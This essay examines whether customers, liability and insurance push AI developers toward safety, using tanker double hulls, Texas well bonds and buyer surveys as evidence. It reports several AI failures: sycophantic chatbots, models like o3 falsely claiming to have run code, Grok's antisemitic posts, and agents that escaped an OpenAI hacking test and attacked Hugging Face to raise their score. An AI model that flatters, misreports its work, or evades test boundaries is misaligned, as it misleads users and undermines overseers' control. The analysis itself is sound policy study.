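Oil spills mostly harm people who have no dealings with the shipowner. A double hull has a second steel wall inside the first, so a rock or another ship can tear the outer wall without releasing the oil. It adds very roughly 10% to 20% to the price of a new tanker. An owner recovers little of that from customers, who pay for oil delivery and not for spill prevention. The United States proposed double bottoms, a partial version of the design, at an international conference in 1973, but other countries rejected the proposal.

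In March 1989 the tanker *Exxon Valdez* hit a reef in Alaska and spilled about 11 million gallons of oil. The US Coast Guard estimated that a double hull would have reduced the spill by 25% to 60%. In April 1990 the oil company Conoco announced that it would order only double-hulled tankers. Four months later Congress passed the Oil Pollution Act, which required double hulls on new tankers that used American ports and gradually excluded older single-hulled ships between 1995 and 2015. The act also increased owners' liability for spills, so both changes may have influenced orders for new ships. But owners could not keep old single-hulled tankers in the American trade by offering to pay for spills.

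An international double-hull rule followed in 1992, and governments tightened it after the *Erika* broke up off France in 1999 and the *Prestige* off Spain in 2002. The economists Yip, Talley and Jin estimated in 2011 that a double hull reduced the average spill in a tanker accident by 62%.

The American law influenced foreign shipowners because few of them could do without access to American ports. A country with many AI customers could put similar pressure on foreign developers. It might also get results much faster, because developers replace their models within a year or two, while tankers last for decades.

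### Firms that could escape liability

Shipowners often put each tanker into a separate company, so that a spill can bankrupt only the company that owns that ship. Shavell's theory predicts that firms with so little to lose will take too little care. The theory doesn't cover how common such firms are, or whether large companies deliberately use them.

Ringleb and Wiggins (1990), in *Liability and Large-Scale, Long-term Hazards*, studied dangers that take years to cause disease, such as exposure to chemicals at work. A large manufacturer that does the dangerous work itself may still be in business, and liable, when the workers fall ill. It may avoid that liability by buying the work from small firms, which may have closed by then and would have little money anyway. Changes in the law in the early 1970s made this tactic more attractive. Ringleb and Wiggins examined where small American firms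 started up between 1967 and 1980, using a regression, a statistical method for separating the effects of several causes. They linked the new liability rules to substantial changes in the rate at which small corporations entered risky industries. Economists who cite the work usually give its estimate as a 20% increase in the number of small corporations. Barney, Edwards and Ringleb, in *Organizational Responses To Legal Liability*, likewise found that companies facing lawsuits over hazardous materials did less of the production themselves and that small firms did more.

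Boomhower (2015), in *Essays on Environmental Policy in Energy Markets*, objects that studies of this kind compare industries, states or firm sizes that may differ in other ways. For example, small firms might have entered a dangerous industry because new machinery made small factories cheaper, rather than because they could escape lawsuits.

An old oil well can leak into groundwater unless its owner plugs it with cement. A small producer could avoid this expense by going bankrupt and leaving the state with an "orphan well." In 2001 Texas passed a law requiring every oil and gas producer to post a bond. The producer could deposit money with the state or buy a surety bond, in which an insurer promises to pay if the producer goes out of business without cleaning up. Insurers charge more, or ask for collateral, if a producer has few assets or a bad safety record.

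Boomhower (2019), in *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow*, used the rule's staggered introduction in Texas to compare producers that already had bonds with similar ones that didn't need them yet, in the same month and with the same oil price. Each producer had to comply when it renewed its annual licence, between March 2002 and February 2003. The renewal month depended only on when the company had first applied for a licence.

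Boomhower's *Online Appendix for “Drilling Like There’s No Tomorrow”* reports that the share of producers leaving the industry rose from about 10% to about 16% in the year Texas introduced its bonding rule. The share rose from 16.5% to 28% among the smallest fifth of producers and stayed at about 7% among the largest fifth. The smallest 80% of producers cut their output by about 5% once they had bonds.

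The environment also benefited. Departing companies left 65% fewer orphan wells for each site they had operated. Violations of water-protection rules fell by about 24%, and blowouts, in which drillers lose control of a well, fell by 69%. The blowout figure is less certain than the others because it comes from statewide totals before and after the law. When Boomhower used neighbouring Louisiana as a comparison, the fall was 51%. The American Economic Association's *Risky business* (2019) reports that violations fell noticeably among small drillers but not among large ones, and that the small drillers with the worst records left the market.

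The bonds had these effects even though they were small. McFarland's *RRC Sunset Review Part III* lists the amounts as \$25,000 for up to 10 wells, \$50,000 for 11 to 99 and \$250,000 for 100 or more. Texas paid an average of \$17,012 to plug a well in 2015, so a producer's bond for 99 wells would have covered only about 3% of the cost of plugging them. Insurance that covered only a small part of an AI catastrophe might therefore still drive out the least careful developers. But Texas insurers, unlike insurers of an AI catastrophe, could judge risk from past accidents and clean-up costs.

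The small bonds also left much of the problem unsolved. The number of orphan wells fell from 18,000 in 2002 to 7,000 in 2010, but rose to 9,715 by August 2015, and Mother Jones (2025) reports that there are now more than 10,000. Texas held only the last operator of a well responsible for plugging it. McFarland describes companies that sold nearly exhausted wells to small operators, which pumped out the remaining oil, then went bankrupt. An AI developer could try something similar by licensing its riskiest system to a company with few assets. To prevent this, a compulsory insurance rule would have to keep the original developer responsible after the transfer.

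### Comparing the cases

| Device | Workable design | General use | Who is hurt without it | What made it general |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Air brakes on passenger trains | 1869 | By 1889 | Passengers and crew | Mostly the railways' own choice |
| Air brakes and couplers on freight trains | About 1887 | About 1900 | Crew | Productivity, then federal law |
| Three-point belts in American front seats | 1959 | 1974 | Drivers and passengers | Federal rules |
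| Table-saw brake | 1999 | Not yet | Users, often employees | – |
| Double hulls on tankers | Early 1970s | About 2010–2015 | People and wildlife on the coast | American law, then international rules |

*Approximate dates. General use of three-point belts means that carmakers fitted them, not that people wore them.*

Companies adopted safety devices voluntarily when the devices also helped their business, as brakes helped the railways. If a proven alignment method made AI systems more useful, it would probably spread the same way, and a law might be needed only for the stragglers. If the method mainly protected outsiders, double hulls would be the better comparison. Shipowners made little use of them for well over a decade, until a disaster led to a change in the law.

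None of the devices became standard mainly through lawsuits. Lawsuits cost the railways too little to matter. Osorio's victory cost Ryobi a lot, but not enough to change the design of cheap saws. The experience of employers after 1908 gives more support to the view that liability can improve safety. Payments for injuries became much larger and more certain, and large firms then began to look for hazards that no law required them to remove.

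However, these famous cases may make voluntary adoption look rarer than it is. When every manufacturer quickly accepts a device, there is no landmark lawsuit or act of Congress, so few people write its history. In the 1980s, for example, American anaesthetists began to use pulse oximeters, which clip onto a finger and measure the oxygen in a patient's blood. Harvard's teaching hospitals and then the national professional society set monitoring standards, some malpractice insurers lowered their premiums, and by about 1990 oximeters were routine in American operating rooms, though no federal law had required them. But people may also have forgotten good devices that no company ever adopted.

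The famous devices are also mostly commercial, whereas the coded locks on American nuclear weapons spread by presidential order. Boomhower's study covers every oil and gas producer in Texas, so it avoids the bias towards famous cases, but it describes only one industry in one state.

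## Surveys and experiments on what AI buyers want

Surveys of AI buyers show a gap between concern about safety and willingness to pay for it. Ford's customers showed a similar gap in the 1950s, when few paid extra for lap belts, though most presumably wanted to survive a crash. The AI surveys are harder to interpret because "safety" can mean several things to a buyer. It can mean data security, so that nobody steals or misuses what they type into the system. It can mean dependable output, such as accurate answers and working code. Or it can mean that the system has no hidden harmful aims, which might show only once it had more power or nobody was watching it. A proven alignment method would address hidden aims and probably make output more dependable, but it wouldn't stop a hacker from stealing a customer's files. Most of the evidence on what consumers will pay for concerns data security.

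### What consumers would pay

*Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market* (Zou, 2026) surveyed 1,999 American adults who used AI assistants. Each chose six times between two imaginary subscription plans, with the option to reject both. The plans differed in price and in how the company treated conversations. From these choices, Zou estimated that people would pay \$11.20 a month to stop human staff from reading their conversations, \$6.46 to avoid sponsored answers and \$2.97 to keep their conversations out of the model's training data. Zou works at Profound, a company that helps brands appear in AI answers.

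Sums like these could pay for an alignment method if enough people would pay as much for alignment. A developer would need about 84 million subscribers paying an extra \$2.97 a month, or about 22 million paying an extra \$11.20, to cover the \$3 billion annual cost in the earlier example. More than a billion people use AI, but Zou found that even among ChatGPT's American users, only about a third had a paid plan.

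People also tend to promise more in surveys than they spend. In 2005 the economist James Murphy and colleagues compared 28 studies that measured both, and the median promise was 1.35 times the actual payment. The gap may be wider for AI. According to Bernama's *Usercentrics*, 52% of consumers in a 2026 survey said they would pay more, by 7% on average, for brands that were open about how they used AI with customers' data. Usercentrics, which sells software for managing consent to data use, commissioned the survey. Among Zou's respondents, more than 80% worried about what companies did with their conversations, but only 18% had ever paid for a plan with better privacy. About 60% didn't know whether their assistant trained on their conversations, and those who did know took more steps to protect themselves, so ignorance may explain some of the gap. Customers would find it much harder to learn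 whether a model is aligned than to look up a privacy policy.

People seem more willing to pay when they know exactly what they are getting. *The Data-Dollars Tradeoff* (2026) had participants bid for a label that guaranteed their data would not leak. The average bid was close to the theoretical optimum, and participants who chose to use the personalised AI tended to bid too much. But an alignment method might only reduce a risk, not remove it as the label did. Participants could also easily calculate what a leak would cost them, whereas nobody can calculate their own share of the harm from an AI catastrophe.

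Trust in AI may have more effect on whether people will pay for it than on how much they will pay. In *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026), people who trusted AI more were more likely to say they would pay a monthly fee for an AI agent, but among people willing to pay, those with greater trust did not offer significantly more. The median offer was \$8.99 a month for help at work and \$2 for emotional support. If trust makes people more willing to pay, a proven alignment method might bring a developer new customers without letting it charge much more.

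### Certification labels

Customers who can't judge an AI system themselves might rely on a certificate. *Beyond Black Boxes* (de Almeida, Glaum and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments that tested this, with 128, 232 and 846 participants. People read about an imaginary AI system, such as one that screened job applications, and some also saw a "trustworthy AI" label with an explanation of what it meant. In the largest experiment, which used a representative British sample, the label raised people's intention to use the system by 0.55 points on a seven-point scale. People who had seen a labelled system also trusted unlabelled ones less, which would put pressure on developers that refused to adopt a certified method.

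The effect may be smaller in a real market. The comparison group read that their system had *not* received a certificate, which may have made them more suspicious than no mention of certificates would have. Participants also didn't have to pay for the label. Its effect wasn't significantly larger for job screening than for music recommendations, so participants don't seem to have valued it mainly as protection against serious harm. *Certification labels for trustworthy AI* (Scharowski et al., 2023) had found a stronger preference for labels when the stakes were high. Its interviews suggested that a label could ease worries about privacy more than worries about how well a model performs.

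These experiments support Davidson's view that the public would defer to a trusted evaluator. But the label worked even though the certified systems didn't exist, so a lax evaluator with an attractive label might help sell as many subscriptions as a strict one.

Without an evaluator, many people may assume that an AI system shares their preferences. *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025) reports a laboratory experiment in which people made choices about risk, patience, sharing and strategy, then earned a bonus for accurately predicting what a chatbot had chosen on a user's behalf. On average, their predictions were closer to the human choices than to the chatbot's. Customers who already believe a system is aligned have little reason to pay for a method that would align it.

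### Flattering answers

Some customers may prefer a system that serves them worse. Language models often flatter users or agree with them when they are wrong, which researchers call sycophancy. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, studied its effects in three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In one, 800 people discussed a real quarrel from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds. The researchers randomly assigned each person a chatbot that took their side or one that took the opposite view. The flattering chatbot had instructions to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025, an earlier version of the paper). Participants learned about these instructions only afterwards.

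People who had talked to the flattering chatbot rated the quality of its answers about 9% higher and their own likelihood of using it again 13% higher. They were also more convinced that they had been right, and less willing to repair the relationship. Yet they described their chatbot as objective about as often as the other group did, so they apparently didn't notice the flattery.

However, the only alternative was a chatbot that disapproved of what the user had done, and few companies would try to sell that. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) tested a more realistic choice. Its 500 participants talked briefly to a flattering, a neutral and a challenging chatbot, unlabelled and in random order. Afterwards, 54.6% said they would most like to continue with the flattering one. They tended to say that it understood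 them best or was easiest to talk to, while those who chose the challenging one more often said it gave the most objective advice. The other 45% would be a large market for a more candid product.

In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) had 200 people discuss political questions, such as a four-day working week, with one of four versions of the same model. One was the ordinary model, two were instructed to be more flattering, and one was instructed to put accuracy first. In separate tests, a simulated user kept pressing each version to accept a wrong answer. The accuracy-first version ended with the right answer 82% of the time, compared with 60% for the ordinary model and 9% for the most flattering one. But participants rated the accuracy-first version lower than the ordinary model, by 0.78 points out of five for respect, 0.64 for satisfaction and 0.52 for trust. They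 rated the two flattering versions no higher than the ordinary model. Participants never saw the test results, and they may have disliked the accuracy-first version's manner more than its independence.

Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, found much the same when the choice had consequences. Their 1,500 participants each made ten decisions, such as how to invest money, and consulted a chatbot about some of them. They then said whether they wanted the same chatbot for a later decision, and some got their choice. People were 1.5 percentage points less likely to want a chatbot again if it had instructions to flatter them more, a difference that could be due to chance. Conlon and Schwardmann also tested 102 other models and found no trend towards more flattery since 2024. Companies may already supply about as much flattery as customers want.

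Training on human ratings probably helps explain how models reached that level. In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked 530 people from 52 countries to compare models without knowing which was which. People preferred the models that the researchers had trained further on users' ratings, but this training also made the models more sycophantic. But the effect varies. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) examines three collections of human ratings and finds that, on average, people preferred answers that were only slightly more validating, often when the user deserved agreement.

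If a proven method made models more candid, the extra revenue from some consumers ($R$ in the adoption formula) could be negative. A developer might avoid much of this loss by teaching its model to disagree tactfully. Companies also don't always want the most flattering model they can build. For example, OpenAI withdrew an overly flattering update in 2025.

### What enterprise buyers look for

A business that buys AI for thousands of employees has more reason than a consumer to check what it is buying, and more power to make demands. But many surveys of these buyers come from companies with a financial interest in the AI market. Andreessen Horowitz, an investment firm with a stake in OpenAI, surveyed 100 chief information officers for *How 100 Enterprise CIOs Are Building and Buying Gen AI in 2025*. The survey found that security and cost had become more important relative to accuracy and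 reliability, partly because several models were now good enough for most tasks.

Menlo Ventures, a major investor in Anthropic, surveyed about 150 technical decision-makers for its *2025 Mid-Year LLM Market Update* and concluded that performance mattered more than price. Only 11% had changed supplier in the past year, while 66% had moved to a newer model from the same supplier. If businesses are this reluctant to switch, the first developer to adopt a proven alignment method might win customers from its rivals slowly.

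Businesses care about dependable output because unreliable AI has already harmed some of them. McKinsey, which sells advice on AI, surveyed nearly 2,000 people for *The State of AI in 2025*, and almost a third reported negative consequences from inaccurate AI. Businesses would therefore readily buy a method that stopped AI agents from claiming to have finished work they hadn't done. These surveys provide much less evidence that a business would pay to rule out hidden aims in a system that already did its work well.

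### Questionnaires, certificates and purchasing rules

Before signing a contract, a large company usually sends the supplier a security questionnaire. It might ask whether the supplier encrypts data, who can read that data, how quickly the supplier reports a breach and whether it trains models on customers' files. The company may also ask for a SOC 2 report, in which an accounting firm examines the supplier's controls over security and sometimes privacy. Both concern data security. Cyber insurers have also found that a truthful answer on a questionnaire can hide a weakness.

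ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in 2023, covers how an organisation manages AI. An auditor checks that the company has assigned responsibilities, assesses the risks and effects of its systems, monitors them and corrects problems. The standard doesn't certify that a particular model is safe or set a score that a model must reach on an alignment test. Anthropic announced in January 2025 that it had been certified under the standard, although neither it nor anyone else had a proven alignment method. Some newer standards, written for insurance, do require tests of the AI product itself.

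Government purchasing rules come somewhat closer to testing behaviour. In April 2025 the White House budget office told US agencies to include terms on privacy and the use of government data in their AI contracts. When a system could seriously affect people's rights or safety, agencies also had to test it before use and keep monitoring it. An executive order that July required agencies to buy only language models that were truthful and ideologically neutral. A strict test of truthfulness would penalise flattery, but a model could pass it and still have harmful aims.

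*AI Governance through Markets* (2025) notes that independent audits let buyers check a supplier's claims without relying on the supplier's word. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) cites polling in which Americans preferred evaluation by independent experts to both companies' self-assessments and direct government testing. But people can support audits in a poll without having to pay for them. *Closing the AI Trust Gap* (2026) argues for independent certification but concedes that it may not change behaviour if buyers don't care enough.

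In June 2026 Connecticut's governor signed a law creating a pilot programme in which independent organisations will assess whether AI systems meet safety objectives set by the state. If a proven alignment method existed, such an organisation could check whether a developer had applied it properly to a model. Companies buying AI could then add one line to their questionnaires asking for the result, and their purchasing staff wouldn't need to understand the test.

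## What customers and developers did after AI failures

Survey respondents can favour safety without giving anything up. After a public failure, customers must decide whether to leave, and the developer must decide what to change.

### The flattering ChatGPT

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The new version praised users lavishly. A week later, OpenAI acknowledged in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the update also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively.

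Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, report that OpenAI tested the update on a small group of users, who preferred its answers and were more likely to come back every day. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought something was off, but OpenAI trusted the users' reaction and released the update. User feedback had also helped cause the problem, because OpenAI had started training on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened another training signal that had kept flattery in check.

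After OpenAI released the ChatGPT update to everyone, the most vocal users hated it. One jokingly asked about opening a "soggy cereal cafe", and ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential. OpenAI decided within two days to withdraw the update. It also added tests for sycophancy and promised to block future launches over it, even if trial users were happy.

Embarrassment led OpenAI to change its product within days, without a lawsuit or a regulator. But the company went back only one version, to a March update that its chief executive, Sam Altman, also considered too flattering. This removed the most obvious flattery but left much of the rest. OpenAI didn't want to lose the March version's gains in maths, science and coding.

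Customers don't seem to have left in large numbers. ChatGPT had about 500 million users when OpenAI rolled back the GPT-4o update, according to Neowin's *OpenAI rolls back GPT-4o update after backlash, explains what went wrong*, and more than 900 million a week by February 2026, according to OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026). New users could have made up for some departures, but not for a mass exodus.

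In August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, which flattered people less and challenged delusional thinking. Some customers said they had lost a friend. OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying customers within 24 hours, according to Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models*. In October the head of ChatGPT, Nick Turley, declared a "Code Orange" and told employees that the safer chatbot wasn't connecting with users. A memo linked to the announcement included a goal of increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year.

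OpenAI retired GPT-4o in February 2026. OpenAI (2026) said that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day and that its newer models could now be warmer. OECD's *OpenAI Faces Lawsuits After GPT-4o AI Companion Linked to Mental Health Harms* (2026) points instead to eight lawsuits alleging that the model's excessive affirmation had contributed to suicides and mental health crises. Both explanations may be right, because with so few users the model brought in little money, and even a modest legal risk could have outweighed that income.

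### Models that misreport their work

False reports about whether a job is finished are a fairer test of customer pressure than flattery, because many people enjoy flattery but hardly anyone wants to be misled about whether the work is done.

OpenAI released its o3 model in April 2025. The research group Transluce had tested an early version and found that it sometimes claimed to have run code on a laptop, which it could not do. Customers used o3 anyway, which was one reason Davidson and the sceptical reader became less confident in consumer pressure. Bellan (2025), in *OpenAI boasts enterprise win days after internal ‘code red’ on Google threat*, cites company figures showing that ChatGPT messages from businesses overall had increased eightfold since November 2024.

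Customers may have wanted honesty a good deal and still stayed with a dishonest model, because no rival sells an honest one that works as well. Suppose, for illustration, that an AI agent saves a business \$490 on each task but falsely reports success on one task in 20, and each false report costs the business \$2,000. The expected loss is \$100 per task, which is less than the saving, so the business should keep using the agent. It would also pay up to \$100 more per task for an equally capable agent that never misreported.

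When OpenAI launched GPT-5, it reported signs of deception in 2.1% of the model's answers on conversations typical of real use, down from 4.8% for o3. Commercial pressure probably helped, since OpenAI presented the reduction as an improvement customers would value. But that pressure is limited because customers can complain only about the deception they discover.

Businesses may not know whether AI makes them money. OpenAI's August 2026 report on how companies used ChatGPT included a table showing no statistically significant relationship between AI use and revenue per employee (Fortune, 2026). A buyer who can't measure the product's main benefit will find it even harder to measure how well the developer aligned it.

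### Grok

On July 8, 2025, Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, posted antisemitic remarks on the social network X, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI deleted posts and apologised. It blamed an update, in force for 16 hours, that included an instruction not to be afraid of offending politically correct people. Removing the new instructions cost almost nothing, so the quick repair is weak evidence about whether xAI would pay for an expensive alignment method.

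xAI seems to have lost a sale because of the scandal, but only temporarily. Wired reported that the US government's civilian purchasing agency had been preparing to offer Grok to federal employees but dropped the plan after the posts. In September the same agency agreed to offer Grok to government departments for 42 cents per department, about what xAI's rivals were charging. The Pentagon had announced a contract with xAI within a week of the posts.

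Bloomberg later reported that xAI's revenue had nearly doubled between the second and third quarters of 2025, to \$107 million, and investors put in another \$20 billion in January 2026. xAI might have grown faster without the scandal. It released Grok 4, a much more capable model, the day after the posts, so the sales figures reflect the combined effect of the better product and the bad publicity.

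### The intrusion into Hugging Face

In July 2026, two AI agents escaped from an OpenAI test of its models' hacking ability and attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers. One agent ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and the other on a stronger, unreleased model. The Washington Examiner's *Hugging Face says OpenAI agent was in system days before attack* reports more than 17,600 hacking actions between July 9 and July 13. The agents were trying to get a higher score on the test, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

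Hugging Face discovered the attack with its own AI-assisted monitoring (*Security incident disclosure*, 2026). OpenAI hadn't noticed it at the time. The attack injured nobody and did little economic damage, but Amodei argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that equally misaligned agents with greater abilities could have caused a catastrophe. He worries that within 6 to 12 months, such agents could take over much of the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

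Customers had little to do with the response to the attack, because nobody had bought the unreleased model and the victims were other companies. Hugging Face's chief executive asked OpenAI to release the details and provide \$100 million of computing for cyber defence, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*. Executives at other AI companies also demanded more information, as Forlini (2026) reported in *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details*. No published figures show business customers leaving OpenAI because of the attack.

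OpenAI nevertheless made expensive changes. Fortune (2026) reported that it shelved the unreleased model, paused training for two weeks and introduced controls that add an average of 20% to the computing needed for parts of training. Some of the extra computing runs AI models that watch other models during training and testing. Experts estimated that the investigation used between \$4 million and \$15 million of computing. If, for illustration, the affected parts of training cost \$1 billion a year, the new controls would add \$200 million a year, at least 13 times the cost of the investigation's computing.

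OpenAI told reporters that the controls weren't a direct reaction to this one attack, but that the attack had made them more urgent. Altman called it the first security breach he had felt "viscerally". Executives may have feared a worse accident, or the bills that the intrusion prompted. Whatever their motives, a near miss led a developer to accept a substantial cost before any law required it. This supports Aschenbrenner's prediction that alarm would change developers' behaviour, but it isn't evidence of pressure from customers.

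### Share prices

Economists measure investors' reactions to news with event studies. They use a share's past behaviour to estimate how it would have moved on an ordinary day, and attribute the remaining movement to the news. If $R$ is the share's return that day and $R_m$ is the return on the whole market, the abnormal return is

$$AR = R-(\alpha+\beta R_m).$$

Here $\beta$ measures how strongly the share's return usually follows the market's, and $\alpha$ is the share's usual return when the market doesn't move. Adding up the abnormal returns over several days captures the effect of news that investors absorb slowly.

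*How artificial intelligence incidents affect banks and financial services firms?* (2024) used this method on five American financial companies that had suffered AI incidents. Their shares lost an average of 21.04%, while the financial industry lost 0.13% over three days. Studies of cyberattacks, which cover hundreds of cases, tend to find losses closer to 1%. An average from five companies can depend almost entirely on one of them. For example, four losses of 6% and one of 81% would average 21%. The companies with incidents also had weaker cash flow and a higher risk of bankruptcy, so some may already have been in trouble.

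These were also finance companies, not AI developers. The best-known case of investors punishing a developer is from February 2023, when Google's chatbot Bard made a factual error about a space telescope in an advertisement. Google's parent company, Alphabet, lost nearly 8% of its market value, or about \$100 billion. But Microsoft had just announced an AI version of its search engine, and investors probably worried more about Google falling behind than about the safety of its chatbot.

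Bad news for one developer can be good news for another, which makes the first developer's loss harder to measure. Brattle's *How Spillover Effects Can Skew AI Securities Class Actions* (2026) gives the example of two rival chipmakers, Intel and AMD. If bad news about Intel makes AMD's shares rise, an industry index that includes AMD rises too, and economists who compare Intel's shares with that index will overestimate Intel's loss.

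OpenAI has no public share price, but its valuation is a rough guide to investors' views. It was valued at \$500 billion in late 2025. A year later, after the Hugging Face attack, it was trying to raise money at \$1.25 trillion, down from an initial target of \$1.4 trillion. MarketWatch's *Anthropic's stock keeps rising* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that attributes the lower target to investors' doubts about OpenAI's valuation and ability to raise cash, and to the disappointing valuation at which Anthropic had sold its own shares.

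Anthropic's shares began trading publicly on November 19, 2026, after the largest initial public offering on record (Ortutay, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, 2026). On November 30, Anthropic announced a delay of at least six weeks in training its next model, from November to January, to improve alignment and make the model harder to steal. Its shares rose 15.86% that day, while the Nasdaq index rose 1.45% (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Shares Rise 15.86% as U.S. Stocks Finish Higher*, 2026). If the shares normally moved in step with the index, the abnormal return was about 14%.

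The delay can't be credited with all of this. Six earlier days of trading are far too few to estimate $\beta$. The shares had also risen sharply on the previous trading day, and were recovering from a low of \$73.85, well below their initial price of \$83. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports weekend rumours that Anthropic had found a new way to defeat encryption, and investors were expecting a cybersecurity announcement. Ygal Arounian, an analyst at Wedbush, didn't expect the delay to affect revenue much unless it became longer. Investors were probably influenced more by the belief that a six-week delay would cost Anthropic little than by approval of its caution.

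### Whether a safety reputation brings revenue

Anthropic has presented itself as the careful AI company since it began in 2021, and it has grown quickly. By its own account, its annualised revenue (a year of sales at the current rate) rose from about \$1 billion at the start of 2025 to \$14 billion in February 2026, mostly from businesses. Bellan reports that 14.3% of American businesses were its customers in December 2025, compared with about 36% for OpenAI.

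Anthropic's models were also among the best at programming, which many of these businesses were paying for. Rob Oliver, a Baird analyst who recommended the shares, pointed to the company's popularity with businesses and to new models that often top the rankings. The sales figures don't separate customers who want better code from those who trust Anthropic's safety work, so they don't show that safety attracted customers.

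Separating the effect of Anthropic's reputation from that of its models would require its reputation to change while its models stayed the same. Something like this happened in November 2026, when a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI lab. More than 100 protesters gathered outside its headquarters on the day its shares began trading. If customers had been buying a reputation for safety, sales should fall over the following months. But sales might hold up anyway, because businesses might never hear about the statement or might trust Anthropic more than its critics.

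Amodei thinks that much of the benefit of a good reputation comes from recruitment. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he describes asking new employees to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's responsible practices had persuaded them. He writes that after a few did, other companies almost always became more interested in the practice. He says that customers sometimes have a similar effect, and calls the process a "Race to the Top".

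Recruiting is a plausible way around the problem of uninformed buyers, since AI researchers can judge a developer's practices much better than most customers can. It also complicates the comparison between safety and quality. If a reputation for safety attracts better researchers, who then build better models, it brings in revenue even if no customer cares about safety. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the recruiting mechanism but worries that some candidates praise a practice because they want Anthropic to hire them. His larger objection is that Anthropic's example encourages rivals to make AI more powerful as well as safer, and that even the best current safety practices are badly inadequate.

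### Calls for a slowdown

Developers' own statements are less encouraging for the optimists. On July 28, 2026, two weeks after the Hugging Face attack, employees of the leading AI companies published a statement, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to help build the tools needed to slow AI development if that became necessary. More than 1,200 had signed by the next day, including senior executives (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

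In September Amodei called for a slowdown himself. He wrote that AI was increasingly helping to build its successors, and that commercial incentives could drive a race to the bottom on safety. He wanted companies in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government help where the law makes such agreements difficult. Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind backed the call. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, went further, saying that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep going at full speed for much longer (quoted in Sloan 2026, *Pacing consensus*).

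If customers, courts and reputation already made enough caution profitable, these companies wouldn't need anyone to slow them down. Their position resembles the last column of the earlier table, where both developers would prefer to adopt a safety method together but each does better by not adopting it. Amodei argues that a coordinated slowdown would give developers time for safety work without losing their commercial advantage, which implies that a company slowing down alone would lose some of it. He also thinks liability isn't enough to ensure safety, and wants regulation as well.

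Critics doubt the companies' motives. The AI Daily Brief's *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (2026) lists several complaints about the employees' letter, including virtue signalling and regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes rules in its own favor. Critics also noted that the companies could simply stop. Warnings about powerful AI can also help advertise it, and a common slowdown might save every leading developer money on computing, much as cartel members benefit when they all produce less.

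The charge of regulatory capture fits some of Amodei's proposals better than others. A company worth over a trillion dollars could afford compulsory audits more easily than a start-up could. But he also proposes making companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much more powerful model to develop the next one, which would hold back the leaders first and give the others time to catch up. The companies' account of the race could also be true even if their motive is selfish.

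The companies' actions without such a rule are more informative. Alongside its training delay, Anthropic has moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security and related work and is moving more than 100 others. It is also trying a 14-day version of the waiting period. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei's view that six weeks is "very substantial" when the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) writes that his group of forecasters, the AI Futures Project, considers Amodei's essay a step in the right direction, but thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown and probably international coordination.

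These decisions give a rough idea of how much extra computing and delay the leading developers will accept without a law. OpenAI has accepted 20% more computing for parts of its training, and Anthropic has accepted a six-week delay. A proven method that required no more than this might spread among them voluntarily, especially after another near miss. But a six-month delay would use up most or all of a typical lead, and no leading developer has yet accepted one that long on its own.

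## What insurers now cover, exclude and require

Nothing suggests that an insurer asked OpenAI to add monitoring after the Hugging Face attack, or asked Anthropic to delay training. Until recently, most insurers had no terms for AI, so a company's ordinary policies paid for damage involving it, even though insurers hadn't priced that risk. According to Lyons (2026), in *Arising Out of AI?*, coverage lawyers call this arrangement "silent AI".

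Insurers now worry that AI can turn one mistake into thousands of claims. Lyons gives the example of a badly calibrated vision system on a production line, which could pass an entire faulty batch before anyone noticed. Insurers have few past losses to help them price this risk, and many are asking permission to exclude it.

### Verisk's and Berkley's exclusions

Most American businesses carry commercial general liability insurance, which pays when they injure other people or damage other people's property. Insurers usually build these policies from standard forms written by the Insurance Services Office (ISO), part of the data company Verisk. Since January 2026, ISO has offered three optional forms that exclude harm from generative AI. The insurer W. R. Berkley has written a broader "absolute" exclusion for policies that cover lawsuits against a company's managers, mistakes in professional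 work and the mishandling of employee benefit plans.

| Exclusion | Policy it alters | Claims it removes |
|---|---|---|
| CG 40 47 | General liability | Bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury", such as libel |
| CG 40 48 | General liability | Personal and advertising injury only |
| CG 35 08 | Products and completed operations | Bodily injury and property damage from a product or a finished job |
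| Berkley's absolute exclusion | Directors and officers, errors and omissions, fiduciary | Almost any claim connected with using or developing AI |

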